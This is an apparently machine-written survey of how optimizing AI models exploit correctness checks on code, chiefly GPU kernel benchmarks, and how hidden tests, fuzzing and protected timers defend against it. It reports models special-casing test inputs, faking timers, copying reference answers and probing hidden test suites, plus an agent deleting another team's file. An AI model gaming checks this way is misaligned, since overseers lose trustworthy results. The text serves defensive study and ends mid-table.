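# Hardening correctness checks against cost-minimizing optimizers: hidden tests, fuzzing, differential testing and protected timers

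## Why an optimizer for cost finds the holes in a correctness check

Program optimization replaces a program with another that gives the same answers at lower cost. Cost here is a physical quantity, usually run time but sometimes memory or energy. For decades, human programmers did most of this work, along with compilers, which rewrite code by rules that preserve its meaning. A newer approach uses an optimizer, which can be a search process, a language model or an AI agent. The optimizer proposes whole new programs, called candidates, and is rewarded when they cost less. Because a candidate may be fast but wrong, a correctness check accepts or rejects each one, and the cost of a rejected candidate is ignored.

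Most checks run the candidate on a number of inputs and compare its output with that of a reference implementation, a trusted and usually slow program whose output defines the right answer. A program can be right on those inputs and wrong on others, so some wrong programs pass. This does limited harm when a person writes code in good faith, because honest mistakes seldom fall in the gaps in the tests. An optimizer is more likely to find those gaps, because the wrong programs that pass are often among the best-scoring candidates and the reward steers the search towards them. AI researchers call this reward hacking. In this setting, an exploit is a candidate that passes the check and scores well without doing the required work.

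### Correct programs and accepted programs

Let S be the set of correct programs and V the set of programs that the check accepts, and write c(p) for the cost of a program p. The optimizer has no access to S. It searches V and returns the cheapest member it can find. If the search is thorough, an exploit wins whenever

min c(p) over programs in V but outside S < min c(p) over programs in both V and S.

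If the check accepts every correct program, the right-hand side is the lowest cost of any correct program. Real checks falsely reject some correct programs, which can raise the right-hand side but never lower it. A stricter check that rejects the fastest correct programs may therefore increase the lead of the exploits that survive it.

The inequality does not depend on how many wrong programs the check accepts. A check that wrongly accepts one program in a million would be excellent against random errors, but it fails completely if one of those programs has the lowest cost and the optimizer finds it.

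Tightening the target has much the same effect as weakening the check. A LessWrong post, *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, describes a sorting task in which the experimenters lower the time limit step by step. Once the limit reaches 0.1 milliseconds, no legitimate Python program can meet it, so any program that passes the tests within the limit is an exploit.

### KernelBench and the ReLU kernel

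Most of the evidence comes from GPU kernels, the small programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor and do the arithmetic of modern AI. Faster kernels save money directly, and anyone with the hardware can measure their run time. They are usually compared with PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, which already calls kernels that experts have tuned.

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, turned kernel writing into a benchmark of 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete network architectures. For each task the model receives a PyTorch program, which serves as the reference implementation, together with the code that generates its inputs. It must write a faster replacement. The harness, which is the code that loads a candidate, feeds it inputs, checks its output and times it, then goes through four steps:

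1. It compiles and runs the candidate. A compile error or a crash means failure.
2. It generates five random inputs of the shape and numerical precision that the task prescribes, runs both programs on them and compares the outputs. The shapes must match and the values must agree within a tolerance, the numerical difference that the check still accepts. Some tolerance is unavoidable, because adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results on a computer.
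3. It times both programs by the wall clock, over repeated trials.
4. It reports the speedup, which is the reference's time divided by the candidate's.

Ouyang and colleagues ranked models with a score called fast_p, the share of tasks on which the candidate is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. In early 2025, the best models wrote correct candidates that beat PyTorch (p = 1) on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. A large part of what models wrote crashed or gave wrong values, so the check mostly had to catch plain failures.

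A year later, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran seven newer models on the same tasks in *KernelBench-Verified* and found different failures. One task was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all other numbers unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked the shape of its input and, if it matched the test configuration, returned the input unchanged. The harness had drawn every test value between 0 and 1, so the outputs were correct and the kernel scored a 374-fold speedup. Hidden tests with negated inputs later exposed the fault.

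How narrow the hole was depends on the benchmark's standard inputs, and accounts of those differ. Zhang and colleagues describe them as uniform between 0 and 1. The release notes for a revised version, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, give the default as a normal distribution, half of whose values are negative. The same kernel would fail the first comparison on those inputs, so whether it belonged to V depended on one line of input-generating code.

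The example also shows that somebody has to decide what S is. Returning the input is the right answer on the inputs that the harness generated. The kernel is wrong because everyone understands ReLU to cover negative numbers too. Zhang and colleagues accept a kernel that works for only one input shape, because fixing loop bounds and memory layout in advance is ordinary good practice in this field, but they reject a kernel that works for only one range of values. No such distinction helps with three of the 100 KernelBench tasks built from short sequences, where the reference outputs zero for every input. A kernel that writes zeros there is correct by any comparison, and the fault lies in the task.

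### Why an honest clock does not help

Hardware limits how fast a program can run if it does the full computation. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 processor. This takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can perform at most about 990 trillion per second, so no kernel that does all the arithmetic can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least another 0.029 milliseconds, but that can overlap with the arithmetic, so the limit stays at 0.138 milliseconds. Good engineering can bring a kernel closer to this limit, but each further gain takes more effort. A program that skips the multiplication isn't bound by the limit, because it only needs enough time to start and return.

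ReLU involves almost no arithmetic, but a correct kernel still has to read every number and write every result. In the revised KernelBench, the PyTorch version takes 6.97 milliseconds on an H100. A 374-fold speedup would reduce that to about 19 microseconds. At that scale, according to the lab, the overhead of launching a kernel can dominate the total. This is only a rough guide, because Zhang and colleagues used a different processor, the H200. The ReLU task in the original benchmark took 0.013 milliseconds, about 530 times less than the revised one. The lab enlarged it so that launch overhead would no longer hide the differences between good and bad kernels. This was a sound fix to the measurement, but it also increased the speedup a kernel could get by skipping the work.

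The timer measured the 374-fold speedup correctly, and a better clock would have confirmed it. Timing can rank the members of V by speed, but it can't show which of them belong to S. The lab recommends comparing every surprising result with the hardware floor, but this catches only candidates that skip nearly all the work. A kernel that skips a third of the work can stay above the floor and still run faster than every kernel that does all of it.

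Keeping the fastest of several passing attempts makes it more likely that the reported result is an exploit. Zhang and colleagues followed this common procedure, with five samples per task from each model. Suppose that each sample independently has a 5% chance of being an exploit. Then about 23% of tasks will have at least one exploit among five samples, and with 100 samples the share is over 99%. The exploit is usually the fastest sample, so it usually becomes the reported result. More samples also raise the chance of finding a legitimate fast program, which is why repeated sampling is useful. Ouyang and colleagues found that taking 100 samples instead of one raised the share of short-sequence tasks on which the model DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch from 4% to 37%.

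### Three points of attack

The ReLU kernel gave correct answers on the tested inputs and wrong ones on others. A candidate can also make the measured time false. The Stanford lab has seen kernels that compute on one of the processor's queues while the harness times another. A third way to cheat is to exploit the harness or the reference. In another pattern on the lab's list, the candidate computes nothing, and the harness looks for its output in a region of memory where the reference has just left the correct answer.

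OpenAI's model o3 produced examples of the second and third kinds in spring 2025, when METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested it before release. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*, o3 replaced the timing functions in one task with code that returned artificially short durations. In another task, it fetched the reference's precomputed answer from the running test program and submitted it as its own.

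A defence at one point does nothing against an attack at another. A candidate that copies the reference's answer passes every hidden test, however many there are. A perfectly isolated clock would still have measured a 374-fold speedup for the ReLU kernel. The table shows which points each defence can cover in principle.

| Defence | Answer | Measurement | Harness or reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
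| Hidden tests | On the inputs tested | No | No |
| Randomized inputs and fuzzing | On a wider range of inputs | No | No |
| Comparison with a reference implementation | On every input run | No | No, and the reference's output is one more thing to steal |
| Enumeration or proof | On every input in scope | No | Partly, where a proof rests on the code and not on a test run |
| Protected timer and isolation | No | Yes | Yes |
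| Models that review the code | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Automated attack and repair | Where the attacker finds a hole | Where the attacker finds a hole | Where the attacker finds a hole |

A few exploits fall outside the scheme. The lab also lists candidates that were supposed to contain a new kernel but call an existing library routine instead. Their answers are correct, their measured times are accurate, and they leave the harness untouched. They break a rule about how to do the work, and a person or program has to read the code to notice.

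### Four ways of counting

Researchers report the success of exploits, and of defences against them, in four main ways.

The spontaneous exploit rate is the share of candidates or tasks with an exploit when nobody asked for one. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured this rate for 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. Measured rates depend on who or what detects the exploits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search the records of its security tests for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

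The attack success rate is the share of attempts that beat a check when the model was told to try. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give models such instructions in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, where their system BenchJack directs coding agents to look for exploits in benchmarks. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on cheating in security tests, cites an agent from the University of California, Berkeley, that scored 100% on a well-known set of software repair tasks by making every test report a pass. Such a figure shows how easily the check can be beaten, but it doesn't estimate how often a model would do the same thing unprompted.

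A third method compares scores on visible and hidden tests. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants a shortcut in the public part of a machine-learning dataset but not in the held-out part, so an agent that relies on the shortcut does well on the first and badly on the second. This comparison doesn't require judging intent. But a legitimate program also shows a gap if it has a bug or fits the public data too closely, and the method misses exploits that work equally well on both parts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tried held-out tests alongside a language model acting as judge and a detector for edited test files. It found that the judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that the held-out tests added very little to it. The tasks were programming problems that didn't reward speed, so the finding may not carry over to kernels.

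The false rejection rate is the share of legitimate candidates that the check rejects. Measuring it requires a set of candidates already known to be legitimate. This rate is the easiest to leave out, but the exploit rate alone is not enough to judge a check, because a check that rejects everything has an exploit rate of zero.

These numbers can't be converted into one another, and even two figures with the same name may have different denominators. Kouremetis (2026), summarizing *Every Model Cheats*, lists three cheating rates for Cybench, a set of security exercises in which a model must find a hidden string. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of all logs. A second study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis's own team, which individually audited 1,518 runs from 22 models, found it in 37.1% of passes under the baseline prompt. The rates differ partly because cheating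 makes up a larger share of passes than of all logs. The teams also tested different models, and Kouremetis's team defined cheating broadly, counting probes of the test infrastructure and web searches that named the challenge, even when the model downloaded no solution.

### Current rates

Reported cheating rates also vary within METR's 2025 evaluation of o3. The Decoder gives a rate of 1–2% of test cases across all the pre-release tests, while METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cheating in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. For RE-Bench, METR first looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three task families where it had found cheating. Reading every run revealed far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced a high score. A plausible reason for the high rate is that RE-Bench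 scores have room to rise, so a model can gain by cheating, as it can when the score is a run time. Many tasks in HCAST, METR's other test set, are simply pass or fail. The RE-Bench figure is historical, since o3 is now several generations old.

The newest comparison comes from the security company Gray Swan (2026), which launched a public tracker of AI hazards on December 1. Its reward-hacking test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came in at 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. Gray Swan's announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for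 five OpenAI and Anthropic models, GPT-6 Astra among them. (The 0.7% does not quite fit with 0.8% as the lowest rate, but nothing here depends on it.)

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reports much higher overall rates, from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scores 47%, compared with less than 10% in Gray Swan's test. Much of the gap probably comes from CheatBench's design. Most of its environments set a hard task and plant a clue that leads to forbidden help, such as a colleague's finished work, and a failed attempt to use that help still counts as cheating. The overall rate is also an equally weighted average of ten categories. One of them, sycophancy, measures how far a model's estimates drift towards the user's opinion, rather than how often it cheats.

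The averages also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-6 Astra cheated in every episode of the menial computation category and in none of the software engineering tasks. The software around the model matters too. The cheating rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6% when Phan and colleagues moved it from Meta's own agent software to a general-purpose one. Explicit reminders to do one's own work often lowered cheating rates but did not eliminate cheating. Much harsher warnings from Kouremetis's team reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%.

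Neither organization measures cost optimization alone. None of CheatBench's ten categories involves making a program faster or less resource-intensive, and its software engineering tasks test whether an agent looks for an existing fix. Gray Swan's scenarios cover more than beating a check. In one that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Even the best rate in these tables would give little protection in a long search for fast kernels. Gray Swan's report, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, sets the target at "very close to 0%" because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If 0.8% of candidates were exploits, a search through 1,000 candidates would include about eight, and it would select an exploit if any of those eight ran fastest.

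## Hidden tests and what they catch

A hidden test is one that the optimizer can neither read nor query freely while it works. Machine-learning researchers have long used the same idea by holding back part of a dataset, called the holdout set, and scoring the finished model on it. Hidden tests are the obvious defense against exploits like the ReLU kernel, which could return its input unchanged because the visible tests contained no negative numbers. An optimizer that doesn't know the test inputs has a harder time writing a program that is correct only on them.

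### What to withhold, and when to use it

KernelBench gives the model its input-generating code, which reveals the exact shapes and range of values. A hidden test can change either. Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes and changed the values. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chipmaker AMD, mainly changed the shapes.

Some tasks need withheld data. In a task from *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an agent must shrink a neural network while keeping it accurate on a set of training positions. A network can pass by memorizing those positions, so a separate evaluator scores it on positions the agent never had. Designers can also withhold whole tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic puzzles and set aside 1,000 puzzles for validation. This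 tests the trained model but doesn't show whether a particular kernel is correct.

Both kernel benchmarks run their hidden tests after the model or agent has finished. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the model writes its kernel in a single attempt, without feedback. A kernel that fails on any hidden input counts as incorrect and is excluded from the speed averages. The harness times the remaining kernels only on the original inputs. This keeps the results comparable with ordinary KernelBench, but a kernel can be correct on every input and fast only on the timed ones.

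Hidden tests can also reject good programs if they contain inputs that the task was never meant to cover. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the reference on every hidden input first and dropped the 2 of 1,000 combinations of task and input version on which it crashed or returned invalid numbers. Younesian and colleagues also ran the original code on the hidden configurations, and did not penalize the optimized kernel for failing where the original failed.

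### How feedback gives the hidden tests away

A hidden test stays hidden only as long as the optimizer learns little from it. Suppose a designer lists 20 kinds of input (negative numbers, zeros, very large numbers and so on) and picks ten at random for the hidden suite. If an optimizer has to guess which ten kinds are untested so that it can skip the work on them, its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 184,756.

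If the harness answers every submission with "pass" or "fail", the optimizer can work out what the hidden tests cover. For example, it can submit a program that is right on everything except negative numbers. If the program passes, the suite contains no negative numbers. Twenty such submissions, each wrong on a different kind of input, reveal every kind the suite tests. The next program can then be wrong on all ten untested kinds and still be certain to pass.

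*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a general bound on this kind of leak. After k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k possible histories, and each one determines the optimizer's next program as if it had been written in advance. If a program written in advance wrongly passes the hidden tests with probability at most β, then a program written after k answers does so with probability at most 2^k × β. In the example, β is 1/184,756, so the bound is about 0.55% after 10 answers. After 18 answers it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. This is the worst case, and an optimizer that isn't probing the suite will learn much less.

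The bound depends on the number of possible histories, so answers that rarely vary leak little. Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, which stops answering once a set number of submissions have failed validation. With a limit of two failures, 20 answers can form only 211 histories, and the bound in the example drops to about 0.11%. However, an honest optimizer also fails often while it fixes its bugs, so the harness would cut it off too.

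Numerical scores leak information about hidden tests faster than pass/fail results do. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where participants submit predicted labels and see how many are right. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that get more than half the labels right, and combines them by majority vote. The combined guess scores well on the 4,000 labels used for the leaderboard but no better than chance on 8,000 others. The false gain grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions roughly double it.

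This can happen even if nobody intends an attack. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who picks the most promising of 10,000 variables, checks them against a holdout set of 10,000 examples and then scores the final model on the same holdout set. The data were pure noise, so no model could be more than 50% accurate, but a model with 500 variables scored over 63% on the holdout set.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The worst-case error then grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, instead of the square root of the number itself. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A hundred AI agents that pool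 their feedback would presumably count as a hundred accounts.

In practice the leak can be small. Blum and Hardt re-scored 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition and found little overfitting, even though its leaderboard had no such protection. They suggest that people who use the holdout set only to check whether their latest attempt is clearly better are in effect running the Ladder themselves. An optimizer rewarded for each pass is unlikely to limit its use of the holdout set in this way.

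These theorems also assume that the designer drew the hidden tests at random, so they don't apply to a fixed list that the optimizer can guess.

### KernelBench-Verified

Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Stanford, tested seven models in May 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.6. They used the 250 KernelBench tasks, minus the three whose right answer is always zero. (GPT-5.5 had noticed all three and returned zeros, for speedups of 34 to 235 times.) Each kernel had to agree with the reference on four versions of the inputs:

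- the original values
- the values times 3, which can expose overflow and accumulated rounding errors
- the values times 0.01, which can expose faults near zero
- the values times −1, which exposes shortcuts that rely on positive numbers

Under the usual protocol, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. Under the new one, they were only 0.88 times as fast, and the other six models scored between 0.47 and 0.80. These are geometric means over the tasks each model solved, and GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues also measured peak memory use, which the speed score leaves out, and found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels increased it.

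Most of the fall from 1.43 to 0.88 comes from a change to PyTorch's precision setting, not from exploits. Recent Nvidia processors can multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, in a mode called TF32. PyTorch uses this mode for ordinary 32-bit numbers only if the programmer changes one setting, and the usual protocol leaves that setting off. A kernel that turns TF32 on therefore looks much faster than PyTorch without any clever engineering. Zhang and colleagues turned it on for PyTorch as well.

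The table shows how many tasks each change affected.

| Tasks | Fairer baseline only | Hidden tests only | Both | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single operations (100) | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| Short sequences (100) | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| Complete networks (50) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| All 250 | 53 (21.2%) | 29 (11.6%) | 6 (2.4%) | 162 (64.8%) |

A task counts as affected by the baseline if at least one of the seven models lost half or more of its speedup on it. It counts as affected by hidden tests if at least one model's kernel passed on the original inputs and failed on another version. Hidden tests affected 35 tasks, or 14%, but this is not an exploit rate, because a single failure by one model is enough to count a task and that failure may be an unintentional bug.

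The effect on speed follows the same pattern. On short sequences, the fairer baseline cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests had a larger effect, lowering the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fairer baseline then reduced it to 0.90. Shortcuts are easiest in simple operations such as ReLU, and a few can noticeably raise the average. Replacing one kernel that matches PyTorch's speed with a 374-fold result raises a geometric mean over 100 tasks by about 6%.

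Negated inputs caught the most failures for every model and at every difficulty level. Only about 30% of those failures also showed up at one of the other two scales, so the versions are not interchangeable.

A stricter check can reject correct kernels and distort the measured speedup. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, while its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The tighter tolerance mainly removed kernels that add up very many numbers, where a legitimate change in the order of addition can produce an error of that size. Those kernels happened to be slow, so wrongly rejecting them raised the average.

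### New values and new shapes

The ReLU kernel used a shortcut only at the tested shape and computed a proper ReLU at every other shape. It therefore passes hidden tests that use new shapes, however many the designer tries. It fails when a hidden test uses negative numbers at the tested shape, because those inputs go through the shortcut.

Other faults appear only at new shapes. A kernel with room for 32 rows can be right for all values at the tested size and fail at 64 rows. Researchers disagree about whether such a kernel is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues accept such kernels and give an example that a ban would exclude, a GPT-5.5 kernel that runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. It loops over exactly 64 channels, which lets the compiler fully unroll the loop. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposal for specifying what kernels must do, instead requires a kernel to work for a whole declared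 class of shapes, and the harness tests it on shapes drawn at random from that class.

Either rule works if the task states it. But the ReLU kernel would still pass a test that randomizes only the shapes, so a designer who wants general kernels also has to vary the values at the tested shape.

Younesian and colleagues measured how often kernels break on configurations that the agent never saw. In 24 of their 196 tasks, all run on an AMD processor, an agent speeds up an existing kernel in HIP, AMD's GPU programming language. In 148, it does the same in Triton, a higher-level language. In the other 24, it writes a HIP kernel from scratch to replace PyTorch code. The agents could compile, test and time their work on several visible shapes. The harness then ran each kernel on eight unseen configurations, including awkward sizes such as 37 and 4003, very long and thin matrices, and sizes from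 real workloads.

They tested eight combinations of agent and model, three times each. Where the original code could handle the new configurations, the optimized kernels stayed correct at these rates:

| Type of task | Still correct, from worst to best combination |
| --- | --- |
| Existing HIP kernel | 93.6% to 100% |
| Existing Triton kernel | 90.9% to 99.4% |
| HIP kernel from scratch | 59.7% to 90.3% |

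The last row covers only 24 tasks, so each is worth about four percentage points, but the gap is too wide to be noise. An agent that writes code from scratch often fixes buffer sizes and loop limits to suit the shapes it can see, whereas one that edits working code inherits that code's generality. One kernel ran 9.6 times as fast as PyTorch on the visible shapes but stopped with an error at 64 rows, because it had reserved space for only 32. A Triton kernel for another task failed in a way that is harder to notice, returning values that were off by as much as 4.70 on an unseen shape.

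Some of these failures come from ordinary specialization, so the rates say little about how often agents cheat.

### The kernels that survived

After the fairer baseline and the hidden tests, 453 kernels in KernelBench-Verified were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, compare the code of each one with its reference. Both judges flagged the same six kernels. On reading these six, the researchers decided that two were legitimate specializations for a particular shape and four were exploits, or 0.9% of the 453:

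- **A loss function (Kimi K2.6, 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch).** The kernel matches each target value with a row of a large table when it should match it with a column. The output is an average over about a billion random entries, and it comes out almost the same either way.
- **A running product (GPT-5.5, 4.3 times).** The kernel stops as soon as the product becomes exactly zero and leaves the rest of the row at zero.
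- **A normalization step (Gemini 3 Flash, 1.1 times).** The kernel multiplies by a constant where it should compute the length of a vector. The constant is right unless one of the groups in the data is empty, which never happened in the tests.
- **A recurrent network (Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.02 times).** The kernel starts from zeros, whereas the reference starts from random numbers. After 512 steps the difference is smaller than the tolerance.

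The running product is a doubtful case because zero times any finite number is zero, so stopping early changes the answer only if an infinite or invalid number comes later in the row. The measured time is a more serious problem. Products of numbers between 0 and 1 reach zero within about 150 of the 32,768 steps, but the kernel would save no such time on a row of numbers close to 1. Timing it on a second kind of input would have revealed this.

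The count of four is probably too low in another respect. Claude alone flagged eight more kernels, which Zhang and colleagues say contain incorrect algebraic simplifications that happened to stay within tolerance on the hidden inputs. Including those, 12 of the 453 kernels, or 2.6%, depart from the reference. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly over edge cases such as the handling of invalid numbers. The audit covered only kernels that had passed, so it doesn't measure how many correct ones the hidden tests rejected.

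Zhang and colleagues removed the four exploits by changing the prompt. They deleted the input-generating code, the exact sizes and the value ranges, leaving the PyTorch program and notes on what each dimension means. None of the regenerated kernels contained the old exploit. This result is encouraging, but it covers only four tasks, and regenerating the kernels might have removed the exploits even with the old prompt. The new prompt also omits the exact sizes, which the researchers themselves argue a fast kernel needs. They did not extend the change to the whole benchmark because someone has to write the notes by hand.

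### Exploits and ordinary bugs

The error in the loss-function kernel could easily be accidental. Programmers often confuse rows and columns, and a test result doesn't show why a program is wrong.

Khalifa and colleagues faced this problem when they gave their models programming exercises with up to three visible tests and kept the other tests hidden. They counted a program that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones as an exploit only if a language model read the code and found that it copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer designed to pass them.

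Khalifa and colleagues give one example of reward hacking and one of an ordinary bug. In the first, the exercise asks for the largest number that divides n and is smaller than n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and the model wrote a program that always returns 1, adding a comment that this overrides the implementation to make the test pass. In the second, the exercise asks for the total time covered by a series of intervals. The model wrote a general method with a mistake in handling overlaps, which the visible tests happened not to trigger. The distinction isn't always so clear. Agreement between the language model and human readers ranged from moderate to substantial (0.60 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement).

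Pressure for speed further blurs the line between cheating and honest error. In one KernelBench task, GPT-5.5 computed a variance with a textbook formula that needs only one pass over the data but loses precision when it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The error stayed below 0.0001 on the original inputs, but rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled the inputs and to 0.089 when they shrank them. This is a common mistake and need not involve any intent to cheat. Because the formula takes less computation than the stable method, a search for speed will tend to select it.

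The harness should reject a wrong program whatever the cause of the fault, but the cause matters for estimating an exploit rate and deciding what to tell the optimizer. An optimizer can use a failing input to fix an accidental bug or, if it writes special cases, to add another special case. Zhang and colleagues warn that their benchmark would face this risk if it moved from single attempts to repeated revision.

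### Drawing the tests afresh

The four input versions in KernelBench-Verified are fixed and public, so a model that has seen them can write a kernel that works only on those four, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Younesian and colleagues kept their unseen configurations private but published the script that generates them, so that other researchers can make new ones.

A designer can go further and draw new tests for each evaluation. In one task in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, an agent must speed up a program that measures how different the two strings are in each of a million pairs. The scorer available to the agent always generates the same pairs from a fixed random seed, so a program that returns stored answers gets a perfect result. The independent evaluator uses a fresh hidden seed, which makes the stored answers useless.

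Fresh tests also address leakage through feedback, because what an optimizer learns about one suite no longer describes the next. Dwork and colleagues note that using a new holdout set for each round used to be the only safe method known. This is expensive when every example requires collecting new data from the world. It is easier in program optimization, because the reference implementation can supply the right answer for any new input with one slow run.

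Redrawing, however, can let a faulty program pass by luck. Suppose the designer in the earlier example draws a new set of ten kinds of input for each submission. A program that is wrong on one of the 20 kinds now passes half the time, and an optimizer that is allowed to resubmit it will soon get it accepted. A fixed suite that included that kind would reject the program every time. A sensible compromise is to test the winning candidate again on several new draws before accepting it.

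New inputs drawn from the same source also miss the same kinds of errors. The loss-function kernel would pass on any number of fresh random tables, because the average hardly depends on which target goes with which row. Catching it requires a different kind of input, such as a table whose rows differ systematically. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each kernel, work out what it assumes about its inputs, and write tests that violate those assumptions.

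## Randomized inputs and fuzzing

Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find one that makes it fail. In a correctness check, a generator replaces a short list of hidden tests and produces as many inputs as the harness has time to run. The protection depends partly on the number of inputs, but much more on the kinds of input the generator can produce.

### How many draws are enough

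Let e be the probability that a candidate gives a wrong answer on one random draw from the test distribution. It passes a single draw with probability 1 − e, and n independent draws with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If a program is wrong on a small fraction e of inputs, the harness needs about ln(1/δ)/e random draws to keep the chance of missing the error below δ. For a program that is wrong on one input in 1,000, a 1% chance of missing the error requires about 4,600 draws. KernelBench uses five draws, which would miss that program 99.5% of the time. Five draws give a 99% chance of detection only if the program is wrong on about 60% of inputs or more.

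A search needs more draws because every candidate is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Suppose an optimizer submits 1,000 candidates and the harness keeps the best one that passes. The probability that at least one wrong candidate passes is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound). Keeping that sum at or below 0.01 requires 1,000 × (1 − e)^n ≤ 0.01, which raises n to about 11,500, only two and a half times the number needed for one candidate. If the harness draws new inputs after each submission, the bound holds even for an optimizer that learns from feedback, because each candidate is finished before its inputs exist.

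PyTorch takes 7 milliseconds per run on the revised ReLU task. At that speed, 11,500 runs each of a candidate kernel and its reference take less than three minutes. Testing 1,000 candidates this way would take about 45 hours, so only likely winners should get the full number of runs.

In GPU kernels, however, e is seldom a small number like 0.001, because each draw is a whole array, often with millions of values. If a kernel mishandles one value in 1,000, every array will almost certainly contain such a value, so e is close to 1. Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels with 5 random inputs and again with 100 inputs. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. Fifty passed every time, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the rest crashed, did not compile or returned the wrong shape.

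*MultiKernelBench* (2025) cites this result in describing its own randomized tests. The experiment found that 95 more draws from the same distribution added nothing, but that doesn't show five are enough, because some faults have an e of exactly zero.

### Faults that no draw can reveal

If the generator never produces an input on which the candidate fails, the candidate always passes, however many inputs are tested. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from softmax, which turns a row of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Large numbers overflow when exponentiated, but subtracting the largest number in the row first prevents this. KernelBench's official inputs, which the paper describes as lying between 0 and 1, never cause an overflow, so a kernel that leaves out the subtraction passes on any number of them.

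In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a kernel for each of the 100 single-operation tasks and retry until it passed KernelBench's tests. Two of the accepted kernels were empty. The tests probably accepted them because their operations, ELU and hardtanh, leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, as ReLU does.

Random inputs may not expose a wrong kernel when a task has the same correct output for many or all inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points to KernelBench tasks such as the mean of a softmax, which is the same for every input because the probabilities always add up to 1, and relu(x − 2), which is zero whenever x is below 2. The researchers sampled three generated kernels per single-operation task, had o3-mini look for flaws and write a test for each, and verified the tests by hand.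 They concluded that KernelBench overestimated the correctness rate by 31%.

An optimizer that can read the input generator can exploit gaps in the generator's coverage. Zhang and colleagues attribute two of the exploits that survived their hidden tests to the model's use of the fact that every original test value lay between 0 and 1.

### More draws against more varied draws

In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much varied inputs add to correctness checks. They took 838 kernels from three published collections, all written in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programming. They compared each kernel with its KernelBench reference on several sets of inputs, under the same rules for agreement.

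| Inputs | Kernels flagged, of 838 | Machine hours per 1,000 kernels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 draws from the task's own distribution | 177 | 24.7 |
| 32 draws from the task's own distribution | 179 | 87.0 |
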